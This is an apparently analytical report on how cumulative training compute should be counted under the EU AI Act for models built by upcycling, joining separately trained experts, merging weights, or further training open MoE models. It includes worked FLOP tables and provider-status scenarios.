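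The effect also occurs without copied experts. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, Liew and Kato (2025) found the same interaction in more than 450 runs that trained dense models further on code or mathematics, or enlarged them with extra or wider layers. For a model doubled in depth, including the interaction term cut the formula's prediction error by almost two thirds. They warn that the interaction matters most for overtrained models, meaning small models trained on very large amounts of text. Llama 3 8B is an extreme case, with nearly 1,900 training tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

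### Adding experts to a model that already has them

A developer can also add experts to an existing MoE model. In *Expert Upcycling*, a 2026 study from Amazon, Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues copy the existing experts, extend the router to cover the copies and add a little noise to the router so that the copies receive different tokens. The number of experts used per token stays fixed, so total parameters rise but active parameters and compute per token do not.

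In their main experiment, they trained a 32-expert model with about 7 billion total parameters and 1 billion active ones on 380 billion tokens. They then doubled the experts to 64, which raised the total to 13 billion parameters, and continued training. For comparison, they trained a 64-expert model from scratch on as many tokens as the two stages combined.

| Extra tokens | Model | Validation loss | Average benchmark score |
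| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 190 billion | 32 experts throughout | 1.339 | 48.5 |
| 190 billion | Expanded to 64 | 1.305 | 52.1 |
| 190 billion | 64 experts from scratch | 1.308 | 53.4 |
| 380 billion | 32 experts throughout | 1.301 | 52.9 |
| 380 billion | Expanded to 64 | 1.263 | 56.4 |
| 380 billion | 64 experts from scratch | 1.267 | 56.7 |

The paper's headline saving of about 32% in GPU-hours, from 41,328 to 27,888, comes from the shorter run, in which the expanded model still trailed by 1.3 points on benchmarks. The longer run, in which the scores were almost level, saves about 24% by the paper's compute formula.

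These savings do not reduce training compute as the EU counts it. Both 64-expert models processed the same number of tokens with the same number of active parameters, so the 6PD formula gives about 3.4×10^21 FLOP for each in the shorter comparison. The expanded model took less time to train because a training step took 2.2 seconds with 32 experts and 4.2 seconds with 64, which use more memory and require more communication between chips.

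This can distort an estimate based on hardware. If a provider measured utilisation in the 32-expert stage and applied it to all 27,888 GPU-hours, it would overstate the compute by about 32%, just outside the Commission's margin. The provider should measure utilisation separately for each stage.

Here the sum is a good guide to performance, since two models with equal totals performed almost equally well. Dwivedi and colleagues explain the result with a bound on the difference in average loss between the two approaches. One part of the bound grows with the share of training spent in the smaller model and with the gap between the best losses the two sizes can reach. The other part shrinks the difference if the copied experts start closer to good weights than random ones would. The first part is small because the best loss a 32-expert model can reach is close to that of a 64-expert model.

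In a separate experiment with smaller models, Dwivedi and colleagues compared dense and MoE starting points for the same target model. Starting from a dense model gave a higher loss in every case, and the gap widened as the target became sparser. When about 3% of the experts were active, the loss was 3.049 from a dense start and 2.808 from an MoE start.

They also tested whether copies should differ from the beginning. Adding noise, resetting some weights and several other methods never beat plain copying by more than 0.001 in loss. Choosing which experts to copy helped more. When they favoured the experts whose weights most affected the loss, a short second stage closed 26.5% of the gap to the from-scratch model, compared with 8.2% when they copied every expert once.

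An outside company that expanded a released MoE model this way could easily become a provider. Active parameters don't change, so the ratio of new compute to original compute equals the ratio of new tokens to original tokens. Dwivedi and colleagues found that a second stage a tenth as long as the first closed only about 35% of the gap, and they recommend at least half as much training as the original. A company that followed their advice would pass the one-third criterion. One that upcycled Llama 3 with 100 billion tokens would fall far short of it.

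### When the sum understates capability

Pistillo and Villalobos worry about the opposite error. They estimate that model expansion, in which a developer uses a small trained model to initialise part of a larger one, saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to reach a given performance. A developer could then build a model as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP while using less compute than that. They suggest that the EU threshold for expanded models could be 5×10^24 FLOP, or 2×10^24 FLOP to allow for the largest savings.

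The range comes from several studies of dense models. One method saved 22.5% of the compute on a GPT-2 model and 44.7% on BERT, an older language model. Another saved 39.2% on BERT, 59.9% on a GPT model and 76.4% on an image model, which is where the top of the range comes from. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure compute savings. If a study left out the compute used to train the small model, the EU total would still include it, and the saving would be smaller.

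In one of their examples, the expanded model reached the same performance with about half the compute, and training the small model took only 1% of the total. That makes the result much easier to reconcile with the interaction term. A small model learns the basics with very little compute, so a developer who expands it early gets most of that benefit. If the developer trains the small model for much longer, the additional FLOPs add to the total but contribute less and less to the final model.

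*MoMa* (2024), a study of models that handle both text and images, found weak evidence of this in MoE training. The study started with one text expert and one image expert, then expanded to four of each. Expanding after 10,000 steps gave a 1.2-fold gain in FLOP over training from scratch, and waiting until 20,000 steps reduced the gain to 1.16-fold.

Two models with a total of 5×10^24 FLOP could therefore differ greatly in capability. One developer could use 5×10^22 FLOP to train a small model, expand it, and use the rest to train the larger one. If the 50% saving holds at that scale, the result would match a model trained from scratch with 10^25 FLOP. Another developer could use 4.95×10^24 FLOP on a dense model and only 5×10^22 after upcycling it. Wei and Liew's evidence suggests that this model would probably do worse than an MoE model trained from scratch with the same total. A lower threshold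 for all expanded models would cover the second model as well as the first, even though the second's total already overstates its capability.

The compute for each stage is therefore worth reporting along with the total. A provider whose upcycled model passes 10^25 FLOP mainly because of a long dense stage could use the scaling laws to contest the presumption of high-impact capabilities. It would also need benchmark results, because the published law extends poorly to large models. If a model gains from early expansion and stays below the threshold, the Commission would have to notice its capabilities and designate it.

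## Joining experts that were trained separately

An upcycled model starts with identical experts, and later training has to make them differ. A developer can instead train several copies of a dense model on different subjects and then combine them into one MoE model. The compute is then harder to add up, because each expert has its own training run, and different organisations may have carried out those runs.

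### Branch-Train-MiX

The best-known method comes from Meta, where Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, built an MoE model in four steps:

1. Copy a finished dense model, the seed, once for each subject.
2. Train each copy, or branch, on its own data. The runs never exchange any information.
3. In each layer, place the feed-forward networks of all the branches side by side as experts. Average the remaining weights, such as those in the attention layers.
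4. Add a router and train the whole model on the combined data.

If F1 to FN are the branches' feed-forward networks, x is the input and W holds the router's weights, the layer's output is:

g1(Wx) × F1(x) + … + gN(Wx) × FN(x)

The routing function g gives zero weight to all but the two experts with the highest scores. The experts already differ, unlike those in a newly upcycled model, so the router's choice affects the output from the start. The averaged attention layers also differ from those of every branch, so the model needs the joint training in step 4.

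The seed was Llama 2 7B, which Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens. One branch then trained on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, another on 210 billion tokens of code and a third on 42 billion tokens from Wikipedia. The unchanged seed became a fourth expert, to preserve general knowledge. Joint training took another 80 billion tokens. The 6PD formula gives these amounts:

| Stage | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
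| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | 6.7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.0×10^22 |
| Three branches together | 6.7 billion | 453 billion | 1.8×10^22 |
| Joint training | 11.1 billion | 80 billion | 5.3×10^21 |
| Total | | | 1.04×10^23 |

The seed's training compute is just below the EU's 10^23 FLOP criterion for general-purpose models, and the finished model's is just above it if all three stages count. They probably do for Meta, which carried out every stage. An outside company that did the same work would have added 29% of the seed's compute, slightly less than a third.

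On average across 12 tests, the joined model scored 47.9 and the seed 40.7. A dense model trained further on the same data scored 44.5, and an upcycled one 46.3. The joined model also beat Llama 2 13B, which scored 45.4 and took about 1.6×10^23 FLOP to train, but four of the tests covered mathematics and code, the subjects of the two largest branches. On their own, the branches were much more uneven than the joined model. The mathematics branch fell from 58.5 to 37.1 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while the joined model did better than the seed on knowledge questions.

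Sukhbaatar and colleagues also compared their method, Branch-Train-MiX, with upcycling at roughly equal chip time. Their model took 926 GPU-days and scored 47.9, while the upcycled model took 1,007 and scored 47.3. But separate dense runs need less communication between chips, so they process more tokens per hour. By the 6PD formula, Branch-Train-MiX used about 40% more FLOP than upcycling, so its small lead might disappear if the two were matched by FLOP, the measure the AI Act uses.

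In a shorter test with 10 billion tokens of joint training, freezing the experts in step 4 made almost no difference to the average score. This suggests that the branches had already learned their subjects and that joint training mostly adjusts the router and the averaged layers. A compute figure that left out the branches' training would therefore miss most of what the developer added to the seed.

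### FlexOlmo

Joint training requires someone to hold all the data, which rules out hospitals or companies that cannot share theirs. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this requirement, developed by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation.

Each data owner receives the same public model and turns it into a small MoE model with two experts, both copies of the public feed-forward networks. The owner freezes one expert and all the shared layers, and trains the other on private data. Since every private expert is trained alongside the same frozen public one, the experts also work reasonably well together. Without this coordinated training, the average score in one set of tests fell from 46.7 to 38.8, not far above the public model's 36.9.

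The router doesn't need joint training either. Each owner supplies one vector, r_i, which starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents and then trains along with the expert. Whoever assembles the model stacks these vectors to form the router. During training, an expert has competed only with the public one, so the method subtracts a little from its score by adding a negative bias b_i. The rule for preferring expert i to the public expert is then:

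r_i · x + b_i > r_pub · x

As an optional last step, the assembler can tune the router on public documents that resemble the private ones.

In the main experiment, the public model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.2×10^22 FLOP. Each of eight datasets then contributed 50 billion tokens, for a stated total of 400 billion. Seven of these datasets stood in for private data. The final model has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active.

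If both experts in a private branch process every token, about 7 billion frozen parameters take four operations each per token and about 4.3 billion trainable ones take six. One branch therefore uses about 2.7×10^21 FLOP, or 6% of the seed's compute. Training the dense model on the same tokens would take less, 2.1×10^21 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion tokens this way brings the model's total to about 6.4×10^22 FLOP, including a negligible amount for tuning the router on 5 billion tokens.

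The finished model averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier way of combining the branches. The paper's headline gain of 41% over the public model does not follow from these averages, which differ by 24%. In a smaller test with four datasets, Shi and colleagues compared FlexOlmo with an ordinary MoE model that had access to all the data. FlexOlmo scored 47.8. The ordinary model scored 46.3 with the same compute and 51.5 with twice as much. The test used only 100 questions per subtask, so FlexOlmo's lead at equal compute is weak evidence that it is better, but the result suggests that separate training wastes little compute.

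### The successors of 2026

FlexOlmo's method works for pre-training but failed when Ai2 researchers tried it on post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found in *Train Separately, Merge Together* that these stages also have to change the shared layers. Their tool-use expert scored 20.3 on a function-calling test when the input and output layers were frozen, and 46.4 when they were not. Their method, BAR, unfreezes more of the shared layers at each stage, averages the diverged layers when it joins the experts, and then trains only the router, on 5% of the fine-tuning data.

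BAR started from a post-trained 7-billion-parameter model and added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The mathematics and code experts had up to 50 billion tokens of continued pre-training before fine-tuning. The overall score rose from 31.3 to 49.1. Branch-Train-MiX reached 46.7 with the same data and stages. Retraining a dense model reached 47.8 without the continued pre-training and 50.5 with it. The best BAR result used all five experts for every token, so the model gained nothing from sparsity. With only two active experts, it scored 38.8.

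Morrison and colleagues point out that updates take less compute with BAR. If a developer retrains on every subject after each addition, total compute grows with the square of the number of subjects, while BAR's grows in proportion to the number. The total that counts legally may hardly differ, though, because if each retraining starts from the same old checkpoint, the latest model is not built from the superseded versions, and their compute did not contribute to its weights.

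Outsiders have also used FlexOlmo's published experts. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) subtracted the public expert's weights from each private expert's and kept only a compressed version of the difference. This cut a seven-expert model from 33.27 billion parameters to 10.75 billion, and the average score rose from 45.46 to 47.18. Some of that gain may be luck, since the researchers chose each expert's compression using the same benchmarks they report, and the compressed mathematics expert did worse than the original. Because the compression took no further training, the cumulative compute is the same as for the full-size experts.

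### Adding up the seed and the branches

Inherited compute can determine whether the systemic-risk duties apply to a larger model. Suppose a developer trains a dense seed with 6×10^24 FLOP, trains four branches with 1.5×10^24 FLOP each, and joins them with 2×10^23 FLOP of further training.

| Run | FLOP |
| --- | --- |
| Seed, counted once | 6×10^24 |
| Four branches | 6×10^24 |
| Joint training | 2×10^23 |
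| Total | 1.22×10^25 |

The total exceeds 10^25 FLOP, although no single run did and each branch used only a quarter of the seed's compute. The seed's compute is counted once because all the branches share it. Adding the full history of every branch would count it once per branch and give 3.02×10^25 FLOP. Including the unchanged seed as a fifth expert would add no compute to the total.

The maximum rule that Erben and colleagues suggested for such models would give a much lower figure. The largest constituent is a single branch with its seed, at 7.5×10^24 FLOP, or 7.7×10^24 with the joint training. Their reason for the rule, that the parts already had the combined model's capabilities, is only partly true of FlexOlmo. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, the public model scored 26.2 and no private expert scored above 27.0, but the combined model reached 30.9.

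*KALAVAI* (Kumaresan, 2026) tests more directly whether the compute of separate training runs can be added together. A coordinator hands out a checkpoint, contributors train their copies alone, and a small router then combines the predictions of all the copies. With 410-million-parameter models, the combination had an average loss of 2.218, compared with 2.229 for a single model trained on all the data with matched compute. The separate runs were therefore about as useful as one joint run, which favours summing their compute. However, the runs were tiny, with about 8 million tokens per copy, and the combined model has to run every copy on every token.

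The sum is less convincing if the branches learn much the same things. Kumaresan fitted a line to six experiments:

gain = 0.82 × divergence − 2.72

Divergence is the average percentage by which each branch improves on the seed in its own subject, and the gain is the percentage by which the combination beats the best single branch. The predicted gain is zero when divergence is below about 3.3%. This prediction rests on only six data points, but its direction is plausible. Four branches trained on nearly identical text would still add 6×10^24 FLOP to the total in the example, but the gain would be much smaller. Their provider could use the overlap to contest the presumption of high-impact capabilities.

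### One company, a consortium or strangers

A company that carries out every stage and releases the result is the provider. It must include the planned branches in the estimate it makes before pre-training the seed. In the example, it would have to notify before starting a run of only 6×10^24 FLOP. If it decides on the branches later, the duty to notify arises when it makes that decision.

The guidelines don't address what happens if the company never joins the branches and sells them as four specialised models. Each model took 7.5×10^24 FLOP to train, including the seed. But under the Commission's lifecycle rule, all four may count as one model, which would bring the total for the seed and the four branches to 1.2×10^25 FLOP. The lower figure makes more sense, since training the code branch contributed nothing to the capabilities of the mathematics branch.

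An outside company that downloads the seed and does the rest itself uses 6.2×10^24 FLOP, or 103% of the original compute. This exceeds the one-third criterion, and the company becomes the provider of the joined model and has to notify the Commission. It probably could not avoid this by counting each branch as a separate modification that uses 25% of the original compute, because it trained all the branches for use in one model.

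When different organisations develop a model for a consortium that then places it on the market, the coordinator is "usually" the provider under the European Commission's guidelines, though the consortium itself may be the provider, depending on the case. If the consortium started from another organisation's seed model, the compute from its members' training runs should presumably count together, since they did the work on its behalf.

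The coordinator then needs a compute figure from every member, which is easier to obtain than the data. It also has to publish a summary of training content it may never have seen, so members would have to supply their own parts of the summary. With methods like FlexOlmo, members can join at different times, so the coordinator may not know the final total at the start. In the example, the seed, two branches and the joint training come to 9.2×10^24 FLOP. A third branch brings the total to 1.07×10^25 FLOP, so the coordinator should notify the Commission when it commits to that branch, before the branch's training finishes.

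The hardest case involves parties that have no agreement with each other. Suppose one developer publishes the seed, four unrelated companies each publish a branch trained with 25% of the seed's compute, and a fifth company downloads the models and joins them with another 2×10^23 FLOP of training. Each branch developer uses less than a third of the seed's compute. The fifth company's own training is about 3% of the seed's compute, and it could be zero with FlexOlmo's method. On a literal reading of the one-third criterion, the joined model has no new provider, even though its cumulative training compute is 1.22×10^25 FLOP.

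The assembler has a weak case for relying on that reading. The criterion compares a modification with "the original model", but here there are five. A company that selects models from several sources, combines them and sells the result under its own name looks more like the developer of a new model than the modifier of an old one. If the modification is measured against the seed alone, the branches are arguably part of it, which puts the share at 103%. The guidelines don't settle either point, so an assembler whose total passes 10^25 should ask the AI Office before release.

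The branch developers face less legal risk. A FlexOlmo expert consists of feed-forward networks and a router vector and cannot generate text without the shared layers, so publishing only the expert may not count as placing a general-purpose model on the market. A website that only hosts the files is not the provider, because the European Commission treats the developer who uploads a model as its provider.

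According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), Danish Foundation Models, the project behind FlexMoRE, wants users to download only the experts for the languages and subjects they need and run the combination on their own hardware. Ai2 had no part in the work. The published FlexOlmo models are far too small for the 10^25 threshold to matter, but if users combined larger experts in this way, each user's model would have a different training compute total.

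### Adding, replacing and removing experts

When a provider adds an expert after release, the compute used to train it counts toward the same model's total. In one BAR experiment, a code expert trained on newer data and with an extra training stage replaced an older one, and the combined model's code score rose by 16.5 points. The compute for a replaced expert can be left out only if nothing from that expert survives in the model. If a provider in the worked example replaced one branch with a new one of the same size, the total would be 1.22×10^25 FLOP without the old branch and 1.37×10^25 FLOP with it. When the developer instead continues training an existing expert, as in BAR's mathematics upgrade, both stages count.

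The same test works for removal. An expert that the router rarely picks is still part of the model, so its compute counts in full. An expert that the developer deletes may or may not leave something behind, depending on the method:

| Method | What remains after deleting an expert |
| --- | --- |
| Branch-Train-MiX | Its share of the averaged layers, and the effects of joint training |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | Nothing |
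| FlexOlmo with router tuning | At most small changes to the other router vectors |
| BAR | Its share of any averaged layers, and a router trained with it present |

When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at generating news, but its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. Since the shared layers had been frozen throughout, the compute for that expert contributed nothing to the smaller model, so leaving it out of the total seems justified. In the worked example, a developer who used FlexOlmo's method without joint training could delete two branches and reduce the total from 1.2×10^25 to 9×10^24 FLOP.

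With Branch-Train-MiX, the same deletion would leave the total at 1.22×10^25, because the deleted branches helped to produce the remaining weights. *MixtureKit* (2025), which presents a toolkit for building such models, notes that Branch-Train-MiX takes the branches apart, so they lose the modular structure that would let a developer plug experts in. It contrasts this with Branch-Train-Stitch, which keeps each expert intact and trains light connecting layers. A BAR developer who has kept the separate checkpoints could properly remove an unwanted expert's contribution by averaging the shared layers again without that expert and retraining the router.

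A lower total for the smaller version doesn't necessarily end the provider's duties. If the complete model was on the market, then it met the threshold, and the smaller version is part of its lifecycle. Copies of the complete model may also remain in use. A provider that offers the experts as separate downloads should probably report the total for the largest combination users can assemble, since the example's four optional experts allow 16 combinations and the provider can't know which ones people will run.

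Developers can also remove experts from models that were trained as a whole. In *EMO* (2026), another Ai2 project, experts specialise during joint pre-training without predefined categories. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into particular experts so that the developer can give authorised users the full model and release a version without those experts to the public. Removing the experts, followed by a light clean-up, eliminates the hazardous knowledge about as thoroughly as the strongest methods that edit weights directly, and the public version keeps almost all its general ability.

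The two versions share most of their training, so their cumulative compute is nearly the same, but their risks could be very different. Since mitigations don't take a model out of the systemic-risk class, the provider would have to argue that the public version lacks a capability altogether. That argument would help only if the version's remaining capabilities also fell short of those of the most advanced models.

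## Merging weights without further training

Branch-Train-MiX and BAR train the model again after joining its experts. A developer can also combine finished models by doing arithmetic on their weights, without any training data. Averaging two models takes two multiplications and one addition per parameter, while training takes six operations per parameter for every token. Merging two 100-billion-parameter models therefore takes about 3×10^11 FLOP, half the compute needed to train one of them on a single token.

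### Averaging, task arithmetic and TIES

The simplest merge is a plain average. If θ1 to θk are the weights of k models with the same architecture, the merged weights are:

θ = (θ1 + … + θk) / k

A developer can also give the models unequal shares that add up to 1.

Task arithmetic works with the changes that fine-tuning made to a base model. Each fine-tuned model θi has a task vector, which *Expert Merging* (2025) defines as its weights minus those of the base, θ0:

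τi = θi − θ0

The developer multiplies each task vector by a coefficient and adds the results to the base:

θ = θ0 + α1 × τ1 + … + αk × τk

If the coefficients add up to 1, θ0 cancels out and task arithmetic gives a weighted average. Any other sum makes the combined changes stronger or weaker than averaging would.

Fine-tuned models often pull the same parameter in opposite directions. Suppose three of them changed a parameter by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3. Averaging leaves a change of only +0.1. TIES, a method from 2023, handles such conflicts in three steps:

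1. Set the smallest changes in each task vector to zero.
2. For each parameter, compare the total of the positive changes with the total of the negative ones, and keep the larger side. Here 0.6 outweighs 0.3.
3. Average only the changes on that side, which gives +0.3, and add the result to the base.

A related method, DARE, sets most of the changes to zero at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

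### Why the models usually need a common ancestor

Swapping two hidden units in a feed-forward network, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, does not change the function the network computes. Two models trained from different random weights may therefore learn the same features but store them in different units. If one model stores feature f in its first unit and g in its second, and the other model does the reverse, averaging their weights blends f and g in both units, and neither feature survives intact.

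Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint mostly avoid this problem because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so matching units stay in the same positions. Averaging the weights of two fine-tuned versions therefore usually produces a working model. Models that started from different weights need to be aligned first, for example by running the same text through both and matching the units that respond similarly.

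### Assembling an MoE model with example prompts

Averaging produces a model the same size as each of its parents. A developer who wants to keep the specialists separate can combine them as experts in one model, but then needs a router. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) presents a merging toolkit that can also run on ordinary processors, and people have used it to merge thousands of models. One of its scripts, *mergekit-moe*, builds an MoE model from dense models of the same size and sets the router without training it.

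The script copies the attention and normalisation layers from one base model and takes only the feed-forward networks from the specialists. For each specialist, the user writes a few example prompts, such as "As a doctor of medicine," for a medical model. The script runs these through the base model, then averages and normalises the internal vectors they produce. The result, ri, becomes the router's vector for expert i. When the finished model processes a token with internal vector x, the expert's score is:

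ri · x

Tokens therefore go to the experts whose example prompts they most resemble. The script can also give the router random weights, but only as a starting point for further training.

In Hugging Face's *Create Mixtures of Experts with MergeKit*, Maxime Labonne combines four versions of Mistral 7B, fine-tuned for chat, code, mathematics and role-play, using five short prompts for each. The merged model has 24.2 billion parameters rather than 28 billion because the experts share everything except their feed-forward networks. Assembling it takes roughly 24 to 32 GB of memory. If the 20 prompts averaged ten tokens each, running them would take about 3×10^12 FLOP, which is negligible.

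Labonne reports strong benchmark results for this model but considers the approach experimental. With only two experts, the assembled model may do worse than an ordinary merge of the same two models, even though it is larger and slower.

### Merging at Cohere

The AI company Cohere used weight averaging to build Command A, a commercial model with 111 billion parameters. Cohere's paper *Command A* (2025) describes how the company first trained a general instruction-following model, then fine-tuned six copies separately for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, long documents and answering from retrieved documents. It averaged the six copies, choosing the weight given to each by manual search. It then trained six more specialists from the result with reinforcement learning, and averaged those as well.

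The merged model kept most of what the specialists could do, with an average drop of 1.8%. Cohere also tried more complex methods, such as task vectors, but saw no significant improvement. It started all the specialists from the same model and gave each a little data from the other subjects, because it found that keeping them compatible mattered more than making each as strong as possible.

Cohere trained Command A further after merging. A small amount of fine-tuning brought many scores back to the specialists' level or above it, and a final stage trained the model on human preferences. Its win rate against GPT-4o on code, as judged by human raters, rose from 30.0% before this final stage to 46.8% after it. Command A is therefore good evidence that merged weights are a strong starting point for more training, but weaker evidence about merges that get no further training.

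Cohere carried out every stage, so the whole process belongs to one model's lifecycle. Its cumulative training compute should include the base model's training once, plus the separate training of all twelve specialists. For the code specialist, Cohere ran the same fine-tuning several times with different random seeds and averaged the best two or three results. Each run included in those averages counts in full, even though the runs taught the model much the same things.

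### How the gain depends on size and number

The largest study of the question is by Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They trained specialists in nine subjects from Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They then tested 10,866 merges made by averaging, task arithmetic, TIES or DARE. The results fit this formula:

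L = L* + B × N^(−β) + A × N^(−γ) / (k + b)

L is the average loss over the possible choices of specialists, N is the number of parameters and k is the number of specialists merged. The other symbols are constants fitted to the experiments. The first two terms add up to a floor that depends only on model size, and the last term is the gap above it, which shrinks as the developer merges more specialists.

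Wang, Gu and colleagues explain the 1/k pattern by splitting each task vector into a part common to all the specialists and a part unique to one. When a developer averages k task vectors, the common part stays the same and the variance from the unique parts falls in proportion to 1/k. Near a good set of weights, the extra loss is roughly proportional to that variance. The explanation assumes that each specialist counts equally in the average, so it doesn't cover merges with hand-tuned proportions, like Cohere's.

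Larger models did better throughout. With all nine specialists merged, the average loss fell from 0.739 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.430 at 32 billion. Merging five specialists gave 85% of the improvement from merging nine, and merging six gave 90%. Llama models' benchmark scores levelled off earlier, at around three specialists. With eight specialists merged at 32 billion parameters, results from the different merging methods differed by about 2% or less.

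This fits poorly with a rule that adds up compute. If b is close to zero, the second specialist closes half of the gap that a single specialist leaves above the floor, while the ninth closes only 1/72 of it. Yet both add the same amount to the cumulative total if their training runs were equally long.

The study also found that merging comes close to fine-tuning one model on all the subjects together, with negligible GPU time. That GPU time can cover only the merge itself, because the specialists had to be trained first, and the EU total includes that training.

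### Two tests with different answers

The European Commission's cumulative total for a merged model includes the compute used to train every set of weights combined in it. An outside company that only merges weights uses almost no compute itself, far less than a third of any original model's training compute and far below the substitute thresholds. It can therefore make a model whose cumulative total exceeds 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider under the one-third criterion.

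How often this happens depends on how a company counts shared training. For example, a company might merge two fine-tuned versions of a base model that took 8×10^24 FLOP to train, with each version taking another 5×10^23 FLOP to fine-tune. If the company counts the base model's training once, the total is 8×10^24 + 2 × 5×10^23 = 9×10^24 FLOP, and the merged model stays below the threshold. If it adds up the full history of each version, the total is 2 × 8.5×10^24 = 1.7×10^25 FLOP, and the merged model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

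The first figure is almost certainly right, because the base's training took place only once.

Adding up the full training histories of merged checkpoints counts the same compute repeatedly when the checkpoints come from a single training run. If a developer trained a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and averaged its last ten checkpoints, this method would give almost 9×10^25 FLOP. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, found that averaging checkpoints from one run improved both dense and MoE models. *Extra-Merge* (2026) concludes from a review of the research that simple averaging is the best baseline for this purpose. As *Model Merging* (2026) points out, the exponential moving average, a running average of the weights during training, is also a kind of merge. It can combine thousands of versions of one model.

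| Models merged | Shared compute counted once (FLOP) | Every full history counted (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two fine-tuned versions of the 8×10^24 base | 9×10^24 | 1.7×10^25 |
| Five such versions | 1.05×10^25 | 4.25×10^25 |
| Last ten checkpoints of a 9×10^24 run | 9×10^24 | Almost 9×10^25 |
| Two unrelated models of 6×10^24 each | 1.2×10^25 | 1.2×10^25 |

A fifth fine-tuned version brings total training compute above 10^25 FLOP, even if the base model's compute is counted only once. With b again near zero, the merging formula implies that this version closes only a twentieth of the original gap. The merged model therefore crosses the threshold when adding another version barely improves it.

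If the same company had also trained all five versions, its own compute would be 2.5×10^24 FLOP, or 31% of the base, which is just under a third. A sixth version would raise it to 37.5%. If five unrelated parties had trained the versions, the company's own compute would be practically zero. The Commission could still treat such a merge as a significant change, and would have a stronger case if the merged model combined skills that no single version had.

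Testing merged models may also count towards the total. Cohere found that a merge takes little compute to make but much more to test, and a developer may test many candidates. The European Commission excludes purely diagnostic evaluations, but its general rule seems to include tests used to set each model's share of the merge, because they help improve the model. Even so, testing 100 versions of a 111-billion-parameter model on 30 million tokens each takes only about 7×10^20 FLOP, less than 0.01% of the compute for the base model in the example.

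### Two unrelated models in one MoE model

If a company joins two unrelated models as experts, each trained from scratch with 6×10^24 FLOP, there is no shared compute to subtract. The cumulative total is therefore 1.2×10^25 FLOP, and the joined model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Under the maximum rule that Erben and colleagues suggested, the total would be only 6×10^24 FLOP.

The presumption would probably be unjustified if nobody trained the model after joining it. Each expert was trained on the internal vectors that its own model's attention layers produce. If the joined model takes its attention layers from only one parent, the other parent's experts receive unfamiliar inputs in every layer. Without further training to correct this, the joined model could easily be worse than either parent.

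Small experiments support the same conclusion. In *Symphony-MoE*, Wang, Peng and Yu (2025) built MoE models from four specialists that came from three Qwen checkpoints with different training histories. Among specialists of 1.5 billion parameters each, the best averaged 41.0 across five tests. Branch-Train-MiX, which was designed for copies of one seed model, produced a joined model that scored only 33.9, even after joint training. Their own method scored 44.1 after further training on a 5-billion-token dataset, so careful joining and more training can produce a modest gain.

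Wang, Peng and Yu attribute most of that gain to reordering the hidden units of each expert, since the score fell to 33.9 without this step. That explanation is doubtful because the reordering, as they describe it, leaves each expert's output unchanged, and an MoE model keeps its experts separate instead of averaging them. The scores without reordering also match those of Branch-Train-MiX to two decimal places, so other parts of the method may have differed too. How they combined the attention layers mattered, because simply averaging them reduced the score to 37.3.

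The company has to work out whether it is a provider before it can contest the presumption. It used no training compute of its own, but if either original model is treated as the base, the other adds compute equal to 100% of the base's. The company therefore looks more like the developer of a new model than a modifier, as does a company that joins branches trained by others.

The question is simpler if one developer trained both parent models, because that developer is the provider of the merged model regardless of the one-third rule. This case is also more likely, because merging tools require models of the same size or architecture. Separate companies rarely make large models that match so closely, but two generations of one developer's models sometimes do.

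To rebut the presumption, the provider must submit arguments that "manifestly" call it into question. The best evidence would be test results for the joined model, each parent and the most advanced models available at the time. If the joined model did no better than the stronger parent, even on the other parent's best subjects, the second 6×10^24 FLOP added nothing useful. The provider could also show that the joined model falls far short of the improvement a scaling forecast predicts. With the Chinchilla exponent of about 0.15, doubling the compute of a single well-planned run lowers the reducible part of the loss by about 10%.

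This would not be enough if one of the parents were already among the most advanced models. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can be that advanced if it was distilled from a much larger one. The provider has to show that the joined model's capabilities fall short of the frontier, and a comparison with its parents shows only that joining them didn't improve capabilities. In the provider's favour, the joined model exceeds the threshold by only 20%, which the Commission takes into account.

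An accepted rebuttal might not last. If the provider later trained the joined model so that its experts worked together, the evidence that it was no better than its parents would be outdated. The provider would have to notify the Commission again if the model's capabilities changed substantially, even if the extra training used very little compute.

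## Released models built by further training of open sparse models

Some companies train an open MoE model for so long that their own compute is comparable to the original developer's, whereas merging models takes almost no new compute. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, says it used about three times as much compute on its Composer 2 model as went into Kimi K2.5, the open Moonshot AI model it started from. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 from another open MoE model using 512 chips for two months, but this probably added no more than about 13% to the original compute.

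Neither company has published a total in FLOP. The figures below are estimates based on technical reports and public statements, and none of them shows that a company has broken the law. Rollouts are the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning.

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | INTELLECT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-4.5-Air |
| Original's compute (FLOP) | 6.0×10^24 | 6.0×10^24 | 1.7×10^24 |
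| Modification, with rollouts (FLOP) | 1.8×10^25 | 3.4×10^25 | 2×10^22 to 2×10^23 |
| Ratio with rollouts | 300% | 570% | 1% to 13% |
| Ratio without rollouts | About 225% | About 425% | 1% to 10% |
| Cumulative total (FLOP) | 2.4×10^25 | 4.0×10^25 | 1.7×10^24 to 1.9×10^24 |
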